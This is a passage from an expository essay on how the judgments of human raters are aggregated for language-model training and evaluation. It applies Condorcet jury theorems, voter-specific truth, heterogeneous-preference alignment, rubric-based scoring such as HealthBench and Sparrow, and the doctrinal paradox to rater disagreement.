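A majority vote would treat these alike, but better training would help with the first and clearer instructions with the other two. Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between age groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the model replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

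The researchers tested the method on artificial raters with known differences by telling a language model to treat content about weapons as safe in one run and content about drugs as safe in another. The method recovered both rules. Across five language models, its rules predicted 71% to 83% of labels correctly. These rules describe what a rater does, but not why. Someone who marks every change of subject as unsafe may think the instructions require a refusal, or may know that they don't and disagree. Oesterling and colleagues accept that unclear instructions and differing values can't be sharply separated, since clarifying a word like "harmful" often means choosing between values.

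Asking raters for their reasons could reveal that one chose A with a student in mind and another chose B with a voter in mind, but it adds to the cost. Oesterling and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. They may instead construct a justification afterward. A developer could reduce this risk by asking raters who they think the user is before showing them any responses.

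### Stating the context

If raters disagree because they fill gaps in the prompt differently, filling the gaps for them should raise agreement. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tests this idea on unclear questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" The researchers added follow-up questions and answers, which could specify, for example, whether the user has a health condition. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. In some comparisons, the added context also reversed which of two language models came out ahead.

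The rise is smaller than in the invented example above, where agreement went from 62.5% to 90.5%. Missing context therefore explains part of the disagreement in that study, but much of it probably came from other sources, such as errors, different weights or context that the researchers did not supply.

Pitis and colleagues report much higher agreement in a different design. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses and two contexts for each pair, each favoring a different response. The context was either a criterion, such as including historical facts about pizza, or a short story about the user. In a check of 100 samples, people chose the intended response 97% of the time when they saw the criterion and 95% when they saw the story. Without context, language models did no better than chance on these pairs.

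The reversals show that changing the intended reader can reverse the ranking of the same two responses, and that people can follow such a change reliably. They don't show that context would raise ordinary ratings from 65% to 95%, because Pitis and colleagues designed the pairs to be easy to judge once the context was known. A sufficiently specific context also practically gives away the answer. In the extreme case, if a developer told raters that the user wants response A, agreement would be almost perfect.

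A fairer experiment would give raters the same ordinary prompt with randomly assigned contexts. If raters told that the user is a student move toward A, and those told that the user is a voter move toward B, the missing context was part of the reason they disagreed. If an irrelevant context raises agreement just as much, the raters may only have been reading more carefully.

Higher agreement also doesn't guarantee that raters are answering the user's question. Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in a predicted preference is at most the error in judging the responses for a given context plus the error from choosing the wrong context. Stating a context reduces disagreement about which one applies, but somebody still has to pick the right one. If the developer tells raters that the basic-income question comes from a student, 95% of careful raters may choose A, even though the user was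 a voter who wanted B.

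## What does a majority show when raters answer different questions?

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the problem with political votes is often an ambiguous question, not the lack of a right answer. Similarly, a developer who adds up raters' votes without settling which standard of correctness applies may be mixing answers to different questions.

### Two readings on one panel

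Suppose the developer wants raters to judge responses to the basic-income prompt on behalf of a student, for whom A is better. A share q of the raters read the task this way, and each of them chooses A with probability p₁. The rest picture a voter who wants a conclusion, for whom B is better, and each of them chooses B with probability p₂. The expected share of votes for A is

q × p₁ + (1 − q) × (1 − p₂)

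If q is 0.6 and both groups have a competence of 0.8, A's expected share of the vote is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The 0.08 comes from raters who picture the voter and choose the wrong response for that reader. A wins in a very large panel, but the mixture of readings makes the vote much less reliable. If the developer draws 101 raters at random from this population, A wins with probability 0.89. Eleven raters who all picture the student would choose A with probability 0.99, and the developer would need about 350 raters from the mixed population to match them.

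The outcome can change if one question is easier than the other. Raters can see within seconds which response draws a conclusion, but they need some knowledge of the debate to judge whether a response treats both sides fairly. If p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.9, A's expected share falls to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. A is then likely to lose even though only 40% of raters have the unintended reading, and a larger panel makes that loss more likely.

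Subtracting one half from A's expected share and rearranging gives the general condition. A is ahead if

q × (p₁ − ½) > (1 − q) × (p₂ − ½)

Each group's influence is its size times the amount by which its competence exceeds one half. If competence is 0.6 in the group with the intended reading and 0.9 in the other, these amounts are 0.1 and 0.4, so the first group must be more than four times as large as the second to have more influence.

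| Share with the intended reading | Their competence | Competence of the others | Expected share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The second and third rows show that more careful raters can produce a worse result. If extra time raises the competence of only the raters who picture the voter, from 0.6 to 0.9, the panel switches from A to B. As these raters get better at answering their own question, they more often give the wrong answer to the developer's.

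Like an agreement rate, a vote share of 56% for A doesn't show whether the raters made mistakes or answered different questions.

Different readings do no harm when they favor the same response. If A is better for both the student and the voter, its expected share of the votes is q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂, the average competence of the raters. With a q of 0.6 and competences of 0.6 and 0.9, that share is 0.72, compared with 0.60 if every rater had the intended reading. The same panel can therefore do well on prompts where the readings agree and fail on those where they conflict.

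### When each voter has a different right answer

So far, the raters who picture the voter count as wrong only because the developer had the student in mind. On a more favorable view, both groups can be right. *What Should the Voter Know?* (Baurmann and Brennan, 2009) describes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of elections, which takes this view. Goldman holds that democracy should promote the citizens' own goals, so each voter needs to know which of two candidates would produce the better outcome from that voter's point of view. If all voters know this, a majority is certain to get the outcome it prefers, and high levels of this knowledge make that very probable.

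List and Spiekermann (2016), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, recast Goldman's thesis as a jury theorem. They replace Condorcet's single truth with one truth for each voter. In its simplest form, the theorem has these premises:

- For each voter, one of two options is correct, and it need not be the same one for everybody.
- Each voter has the same probability, greater than one half, of voting for the option that is correct for that voter.
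- Voters judge independently.

The overall truth is the option that is correct for most voters. The conclusion is that the probability of the majority choosing this option increases as the group grows and approaches 1.

Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, shows why this works. Let the option be correct for n/2 + a of the n voters, and let everyone's competence be ½ + b. The average probability of a vote for the option is then

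½ + 2ab/n

Since a and b are positive, the average is more than one half. If A is correct for 60 of 100 voters and competence is 0.8, then a is 10, b is 0.3, and the average is 0.56, as in the model with two readings. Errors in the smaller group add votes for the larger group's correct answer, but the larger group makes more errors.

Convergence to 1 also requires the majority's share to stay above one half by a fixed amount as the group grows. If A is correct for only one voter more than B and competence is 0.8, A wins with probability 0.53 among 101 voters and 0.51 among 1,001. Equal competence matters too. If competence is 0.6 among the voters for whom A is correct and 0.9 among the rest, B wins even when A is correct for 60% of the voters.

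Economists have a related result for voters who want different things and each have some private information about the facts. In a large election, the winner is the option that would have won if everyone had known the facts. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) describes this as a version of Condorcet's theorem. The paper also proves that someone who gives the voters additional information can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, a situation where no voter gains by voting differently. The theorem therefore depends on where voters get their information, even if they all pursue their own goals.

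### Why the overall truth depends on who votes

When the truth is specific to each voter, adding voters can change the correct result, whereas adding jurors to a trial doesn't change whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose response A is right for 60 raters and response B is right for 40, so A is the overall truth. If the developer hires 50 more raters for whom B is right, B becomes the overall truth because it is right for 90 of the 150, even though the responses are the same and nobody has made a mistake.

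Berndt Rasmussen uses a Stockholm referendum to show how much the choice of voters can matter. In 2006 the City of Stockholm voted on whether to make a congestion tax permanent, and about 53% voted yes. People in the surrounding municipalities objected that the tax affected them too, and 14 municipalities held their own referendums, in which about 60% of voters opposed the tax. Combining all the ballots would have produced a "no" majority of about 52.5%. If everyone voted on whether the tax was good for them, the city's result and the combined result could both be correct, each for a different group of people.

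OpenAI's *Collective alignment* project comes fairly close to Goldman's picture because it asked participants for their own preferences. Each participant could be right or wrong about which response suited them. A large majority would be good evidence of what suits most participants, but not necessarily of what suits other users. People can misjudge even what suits themselves, and Baurmann and Brennan note that voters cannot be sure in advance how they will later evaluate an outcome. For example, a student might prefer response A today and discover during the debate that it left out the main objection.

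When raters must infer what the writer of a prompt wanted, they are all looking for the same fact, because one person wrote the prompt. Condorcet's original theorem is therefore the relevant one. A rater who imagines that a voter wrote the prompt, when a student did, is wrong about that fact, even if the rater chooses a good response for a voter.

A developer may care less about that one person than about everyone who will send a similar prompt. Suppose 60% of these users are students and 40% are voters looking for a conclusion, so A suits most of them. The raters' votes will reflect this only if raters picture students and voters in roughly the same proportions. If only 35% of the raters picture a student, and everyone has a competence of 0.8, A's expected share of the votes is (0.35 × 0.8) + (0.65 × 0.2) = 0.41, so a large panel picks B. Goldman's theory doesn't face this problem, because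 the voters are the people whose goals count.

The developer could instead ask every rater which response would suit most users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether groups find the collective truth more easily by voting on what is good for each person or on what is good for all. In the two-group model, if A suits 60% of people and each judges their own case with a competence of 0.8, A's expected share of the vote is 0.56. Asking which response suits most users would therefore work better if raters' competence on that harder question is above 0.56. Either method can work, but letting each rater choose which question to answer creates a new problem.

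### Wolff's mixed-motivation problem

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this problem in 1994 with an example that Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarizes. An electorate chooses between A and B. A serves the interests of 40% of voters, and B serves the interests of the other 60%. In both groups, 80% believe that B is better for the common good. The 40% vote for their own interests, while the 60% vote for what they think is the common good.

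| Voters | Question they answer | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% whose interests favor A | Which option is better for me? | 40% | 0% |
| 60% whose interests favor B | Which option is better for everyone? | 12% | 48% |
| All | | 52% | 48% |

A wins, although B would have won with 60% if everyone had voted for their own interests and with 80% if everyone had voted on the common good. The result therefore doesn't show which option serves most people or which one most people think is right.

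Berndt Rasmussen replies that mistakes cause this result, not mixed motives. Like Wolff, she takes the common good in this example to be whatever serves the majority's interests, which is B. If all voters correctly vote for their own interests, B wins. If they then switch to voting for the common good one at a time, again without error, B's voters stay with B and A's voters move to B. B never loses a vote, so it wins however many people switch. In Wolff's example, A wins only because a fifth of the people who vote on the common good are wrong about it.

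She adds an example without mixed motives, in which everyone votes for their own interests. But 20% of the people whose interests favor B mistakenly think A is better for them, so A again gets 52% of the vote.

Her argument shows that some error is necessary. Wolff accepts this, since his stated key assumption is that "morally motivated individuals can make a mistake about what morality requires". But mixed motives can still matter. If everyone votes on the common good and 20% are wrong, B still wins with 80% of the vote. In her example, errors alone defeat B only because the smaller group makes none. If 20% of each group misjudge their interests, B gets 48% + 8% = 56% of the vote and wins. An error rate that would be harmless if everyone answered the same question can therefore reverse the result when people answer different ones.

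The earlier conclusion that different readings do no harm when they favor the same response came from a model in which everyone with the same reading had the same probability of choosing A. In Wolff's example, the question people answer depends on which answer they would give. Only people whose interests favor A ask about their own interests. If voters chose a question by tossing a coin, B would get an average of 70% of the vote.

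Futility Closet notes that such an exact division of motives may be unlikely. But a weaker version is plausible among raters. Those who feel strongly that basic income is a bad idea may choose the response they agree with, while those who mildly favor it try to guess what most users would find fair. Even if most raters personally prefer B and most think B is fairer, A could win. The developer would see a narrow majority for A and might think the raters were closely divided over quality.

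Berndt Rasmussen's defense of mixed motives covers people who correctly vote for either their own interests or everyone's, but not people who vote for the interests of some smaller group, such as their family. A rater who picks the response least likely to embarrass the company may be voting for the interests of such a group.

### What a count of votes leaves out

Suppose that 90 of 100 people who ask whether coffee is healthy would be slightly better off with a short answer. The other ten take a heart medicine and need the warning in a longer answer. If the short answer is worth 1 point to each of the 90 and the warning is worth 50 points to each of the ten, the longer answer is better overall, with a total of 500 points against 90. But if each user's interests were judged by a different, perfectly competent rater, a majority of the raters would still choose the short answer.

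Each person's vote records which response is better for them, but not how much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes another definition of the overall truth, under which the correct option is the one with the highest total value across all individuals. By that standard, the theorem about voter-specific truths can imply that a group becomes more and more likely to choose the wrong option as it grows.

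Large losses for a minority can outweigh small losses for the majority, whether on a single question or over a series of them. In one of Berndt Rasmussen's examples, a pub asks its customers to vote on which sport to show, whether to charge for entry in exchange for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. The customers form three groups of about the same size. One desperately wants to watch football, another strictly opposes the charge, and the third is allergic to smoke. On each issue, the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite, so each group wins two votes it hardly cares about, loses the one that matters to it, and stays away from the pub. A developer who settles length, tone and warnings by separate majority votes could likewise end up with responses that everyone dislikes.

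Berndt Rasmussen examines a voting rule that gives people votes in proportion to their stakes. If the stakes are known and everyone votes correctly for their own interests, the rule picks the option with the highest total value. But giving a rater more votes does not add independent judgments. Suppose one rater has three votes and two others have one each. The first rater decides every result alone, so if that rater is right with probability 0.6, the panel is too. A majority of five independent raters with the same competence and one vote each would be right with probability 0.683. Giving more weight to the people most affected can therefore make a panel less reliable at finding what is good for them.

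### Can one language model serve everyone?

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study what a developer can learn about such stakes from comparisons. They divide people into types, each with its own scores for the responses, and assume that a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with those scores. The developer won't know which type a future user belongs to, so it wants a single language model that serves all types.

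Someone first has to decide how to combine the types' scores. Comparisons determine each type's scores only up to an added constant, so the combined ranking shouldn't depend on the constants. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that only weighted sums of the types' scores meet this requirement, and they choose the average. Their result rules out ranking responses by the lowest score any type gives them. Suppose one type gives A a 2 and B a 1, and another gives A a 0 and B a 3. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second type's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. B has the higher average in both cases.

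Shirali and colleagues then prove that no method can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Two imaginary populations show why:

- In one, everybody scores response X 0.35 points above Y.
- In the other, 80% score X one point above Y, and 20% score Y five points above X.

X wins about 58.6% of comparisons in both populations, but in the second, Y's average score is 0.2 points higher. A person for whom Y leads by five points is almost certain to choose Y, but that choice counts as only one vote.

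As a result, standard training can favor responses that nobody likes much. In an example from the paper, three types of rater are equally common. One wants long summaries, one wants short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones.

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

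The medium summary has the lowest average but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Standard training follows the Borda rule, so with enough data it ranks the medium summary first.

The developer can do better by recording who made each judgment. If the data show which pairs of judgments came from the same person, the developer can estimate how much the types differ and partly correct for the difference.

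A developer who has a label from every type on every comparison can recover the correct average by using only the unanimous cases. When the three types compare a medium summary with a long one, all of them choose the long one 6.9% of the time and the medium one 2.5% of the time. The ratio is e, or about 2.72, which corresponds to a total lead of one point and an average lead of a third of a point, exactly the difference in the table. But this method discards the other 91% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types and the developer trains the language model directly on the comparisons, any method that reliably finds the best model must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

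They tested the unanimous method on a real set of prompts and responses, with artificial labels from three types of rater who preferred different response lengths. Reward models trained in the standard way agreed with the average score in 89.6% of test cases, and those trained on unanimous labels did so in 93.9%. For language models trained directly on the labels, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Since the researchers created the types, these figures do not measure how well a developer could identify types among real raters.

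To use all the data, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type of rater and average the models' scores. This costs more and requires knowing each rater's type. Type is harder to identify when raters differ in how they read a prompt than when they differ in stable tastes, because someone who pictures a student for one prompt may picture a voter for the next.

Shirali and colleagues stress that choosing an average is a social and political decision, and that the resulting model is a tool for making decisions, not a true representation of people's collective interests. An average also gives weight to every reading, including mistaken ones. If 40% of raters overlooked an instruction to judge for a student, their scores would count for 40% of the result, even if no user wanted what those raters had in mind.

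## Can the task be turned back into yes-or-no questions?

A rater who has to say which response is better must first decide who the user is, which qualities matter and how much each one counts. A developer can spare raters some of these decisions by asking narrower questions, such as whether a response states a tax rule correctly or whether it threatens anyone. Each question has two possible answers, as in Condorcet's theorem, and often a fact makes one of them right. Coyne similarly advises judging different qualities separately. But the developer must then combine the answers into a verdict on the whole response, and that verdict can depend on the method used to combine them.

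Four projects show the range of designs. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 medical conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a similar test from 2,500 Chinese medical cases. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used lists of criteria, called rubrics, to train a model.

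| Project | Who writes the criteria | Who judges the responses | How the answers become a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Researchers, drawing on published work about harms | Paid raters, then a reward model trained on their answers | The average rule score is added to an overall preference score |
| HealthBench | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | Points for the criteria met, compared with the maximum |
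| ClinConsensus | Physicians, 30 criteria per case | GPT-5.1 | No credit below 10 criteria met, then rising credit |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Language models, working from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | A weighted share of the criteria met, or one overall score from 1 to 10 |

### Do narrower questions raise agreement?

The rules for the chatbot Sparrow include "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice. Raters saw one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then said whether it had. To test whether this was better than asking about harm in general, Glaese and colleagues had two raters judge each of 1,078 dialogues against every rule and against a general ban on harmful statements. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule on harm and 0.37 on whether it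 had broken the general one.

Specific rules also made the data more useful for training. The researchers trained one model to judge each rule separately and another to judge only whether a dialogue broke any rule. Given one dialogue that broke a rule and one that did not, the first model identified the rule-breaking dialogue 85% of the time and the second 77%.

A yes-or-no format does not produce agreement by itself. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned people to three groups of 20, each with different instructions. The last column uses the same kind of scale as before.

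| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines increased agreement, but people given only a short definition agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinion. These two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that the people given only a short definition largely fell back on their own views.

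They call the first kind of instruction descriptive, because raters report their own beliefs, and the guided kind prescriptive, because raters apply one belief that the developer has chosen. Under prescriptive instructions, an answer is correct if it matches what the guidelines imply about the post. A large majority is then good evidence that the post meets the guidelines, but not that the guidelines are right about hatred. If the guidelines contain a mistake, careful raters will all repeat it. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know, and a majority vote discards it. Coyne similarly suggests recording the percentage of "yes" answers when the question is about a community's standards, and using Condorcet's reasoning only for objective facts.

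### What happens when experts judge the criteria?

Doctors still disagree when they answer yes-or-no questions about medical responses. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments in which physicians said whether a response met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. That rate is higher than it sounds, because physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree in only 35% of cases.

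HealthBench normally uses GPT-4.1 instead of physicians to judge the criteria. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes the scoring, which compares the total score for the criteria a response meets with the highest possible score. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for one physician, but not for a panel whose errors cancel out.

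Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement and found that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in answers. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high for prompts that lacked context or were ambiguous as for clear ones. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

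### Do rubrics improve training?

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini would score highly. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
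| The response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In every row, the judge gave one overall score. Specific criteria clearly helped, and criteria written by a model worked about as well as those written by physicians if the model had a good answer to work from. However, the test also consists of criteria, so a model trained on checklists has an advantage. That advantage is a less likely explanation for the results of another experiment, in which rubrics improved scores on a multiple-choice science test by up to 7% in relative terms.

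Researchers have since combined rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions that have known answers, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that the combination works better than either alone. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use rubrics to train agents.

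### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose an explanation of a tax deduction is acceptable only if it states the rule correctly, covers the exceptions and is easy to follow. Three raters judge it:

| | Correct rule | Covers the exceptions | Easy to follow | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

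For each criterion, two of the three raters think the response meets it, yet all three reject the response, and no rater has been inconsistent. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when several judges apply a legal doctrine with more than one condition. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives a version with this pattern of votes.

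The developer can avoid the inconsistency in two ways. Under the premise-based procedure, raters vote on each criterion, and the response passes if it wins all three votes. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each rater decides privately whether the response meets all three criteria and votes only on that overall verdict. The response in the table passes under the first procedure but fails under the second.

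### Which procedure finds the right answer?

Suppose that the response meets all three criteria. Raters judge independently of one another, and each rater judges the three criteria independently, with a competence of 0.7 on each. A rater approves the response only if they judge all three criteria correctly, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Each rater will therefore probably reject the response, which is the wrong verdict, even though they are usually right about each criterion.

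If 11 raters vote on the overall verdict, the probability that a majority of at least six approves is about 0.14. If they vote on each criterion, each majority is right with probability 0.922, and all three are right with probability 0.922³, or about 0.78. With 101 raters, the overall vote approves the response with probability below 0.001, while the criterion-by-criterion vote is almost certain to approve it.

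Both results follow from Condorcet's theorem, because competence is above one half on each criterion but below one half on the overall verdict. When the response is acceptable, adding voters makes the overall vote more accurate only if p³ exceeds one half, which requires a competence of at least 0.794 on each criterion. List shows that this threshold rises toward 1 as the number of criteria grows. It is 0.933 for ten criteria and 0.977 for 30.

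The comparison changes if the response is unacceptable. Suppose it meets two criteria and fails the third. A rater wrongly approves it only by getting the first two right and the third wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The table gives the probability of a correct verdict.

| Criteria the response meets | One rater | 11 raters, overall vote | 11 raters, vote on each criterion |
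|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.343 | 0.137 | 0.783 |
| Two | 0.853 | 0.998 | 0.934 |
| One | 0.937 | above 0.999 | 0.994 |
| None | 0.973 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The overall vote is better at rejecting bad responses because a rater votes "no" if they think they see any fault, even if the response's actual fault is a different one. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, study this problem using the example of a university department that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. They find that the overall vote is more reliable in some cases, typically when the committee is small, its members are not very competent and few candidates deserve tenure.

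In the example with 11 raters, suppose that every unacceptable response fails exactly one criterion. The overall vote is then right more often only if fewer than about 9% of responses are acceptable. Even if only 5% are acceptable, the overall vote is right 95.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 95% someone would get by rejecting everything without reading it.

A developer may still prefer the overall vote if approving a bad response is much worse than rejecting a good one. When acceptable responses and responses with one fault are equally common, the overall vote has the lower expected harm if a wrong approval is more than about ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection, as it might be for drug doses. But adding raters would also make the criterion-by-criterion vote safer, without rejecting most of the good responses.

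### Right for the wrong reasons

Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish between reaching the correct verdict and reaching it for the right reasons. If the explanation of the tax deduction is faulty only because it omits an exception, a rater who rejects it as hard to follow is right by luck. When a rater's competence is 0.7 on each criterion and the explanation has one fault, the rater judges all three criteria correctly in only 40% of correct rejections.

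The criterion-by-criterion vote always does at least as well by this stricter standard. If a majority of raters each judge every criterion correctly, the vote on each criterion must be correct. But the votes can also all be correct when a different majority is right on each criterion. With 11 raters, the three votes are all correct with probability 0.78, whichever criteria the response meets. The probability that a majority of raters each judge all three criteria correctly is only 0.14.

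The reasons matter to a developer who wants to fix a fault, since a "no" alone doesn't identify it. They also matter when a response reaches a correct answer by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* mentions rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious steps, which checking only the final answer would miss.

These calculations require each rater's judgments of different criteria to be independent. List considers the opposite extreme, in which a rater who is right about one criterion is right about all of them. Competence on the overall verdict is then also 0.7, the two procedures always agree, and a majority of 11 raters is right with probability 0.92. Real raters probably fall in between, because someone who reads carefully will tend to do well on every criterion.

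### One judge and many criteria

Splitting the verdict helps in the example because a majority vote corrects errors on each criterion before those errors combine. A single judge gets no such correction. If GPT-4.1 had a competence of 0.7 on each of three criteria, it would recognize an acceptable response with probability 0.343 whether it answered three questions or one. A single judge gains only if narrower questions are easier to answer correctly, and Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence that they are. When judges of various sizes scored pairs of medical responses, they favored the better one more often when given the criteria, and small models improved most.

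HealthBench and similar projects also add up the answers instead of requiring a response to meet every criterion, so one error no longer decides the result. Suppose one response meets 24 of 30 criteria, another meets 18, and a judge is right about each criterion with probability 0.7. On average, the judge credits the first response with 18.6 criteria and the second with 16.2. If the errors are independent, the better response gets the higher total with probability about 0.70. This rises to about 0.98 if 11 such judges vote on each criterion. However, the errors will not be independent if a fluent style makes a judge too generous on every criterion.

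Adding up the criteria can let minor merits outweigh a serious fault. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric with one essential, two important and three optional criteria would then have a total weight of 3.3. A response that fails only the essential criterion would score 2.3/3.3, or 0.70, which is higher than the 1.7/3.3, or 0.52, for a response that meets only the essential criterion and one important one.

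Gunjal and colleagues accept that fixed weights can be brittle. As an alternative, they give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score, which did best in their experiments. This avoids hand-picked weights but hides how the judge weighs the criteria, which the rubric was partly meant to show.

Zheng and colleagues try to keep a response from earning a good score through scattered merits. A response that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria scores zero, one that meets 10 gets 1/21 of full credit, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. But all criteria count equally, so a response can pass the threshold and still recommend a dangerous dose. They acknowledge this, say that the score does not replace a safety audit, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

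### Who chooses the criteria, and what do they leave out?

Choosing criteria means deciding what a good response is. For the basic-income prompt, a developer who asks whether a response avoids taking sides has already decided the question that divided raters over A and B. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can exclude minority views if people who hold those views have no part in writing them, but they point out that written guidelines at least make the chosen belief visible, so that others can challenge it. Bovens and Rabinowicz report a similar argument for voting on premises, which makes a group's reasons public and open to dispute.

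Written criteria also leave gaps. Glaese and colleagues did not aim for a complete set of rules. When raters tried to break the general ban on harm, at least 19 of 566 dialogues revealed harms that no specific rule covered. They suggest keeping a general question alongside the specific ones to discover new rules. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correct information, worked worse than criteria written for each prompt, because it missed what a particular prompt required.

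Longer lists are not necessarily better. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that too few criteria missed a case's main content and too many spread the score over minor details, so they settled on 30. They then had practicing physicians answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. The threshold of 10 comes from this result. The physicians who answered may have left out important points, or they may have given short, sensible answers that the checklist undervalued. We can't tell which from the percentage, so a response that meets more criteria than a physician's is not necessarily better.

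How finely a developer divides a criterion can also change the result. Suppose a response must tell the user where to get help, and it names a tax office and a charity. One rater thinks only the office is suitable, another thinks only the charity is, and a third thinks neither is. Two of the three agree that the response names a suitable source of help. But if the developer asks about the office and the charity separately, the raters reject each one by two votes to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this instability a weakness of voting on premises but leave open how serious it is.

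They also point out that the procedure invites strategic voting. A rater who wants a response to fail can mark a criterion as unmet despite believing it is met, in case the other raters decide that the response meets the remaining criteria. But they suggest that separate votes may help when people would otherwise ignore some of the official criteria or add their own. That may be the stronger consideration for a developer whose raters interpret "better" in different ways.

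Even with a complete and accurate checklist, a rater may not be able to tell which of two responses is better. Two explanations of a tax deduction can both state the rule, cover the exceptions and be easy to follow, yet a user may learn much more from one of them. The developer could add criteria until the two responses score differently, but choosing the criterion that separates them amounts to choosing the winner. Glaese and colleagues also had Sparrow's raters pick the best of several responses, and they combined those preferences with the rules when training the chatbot. Many of the raters who picked favorites had never worked on the rules, and the researchers suspect that some unknowingly chose responses that broke them.
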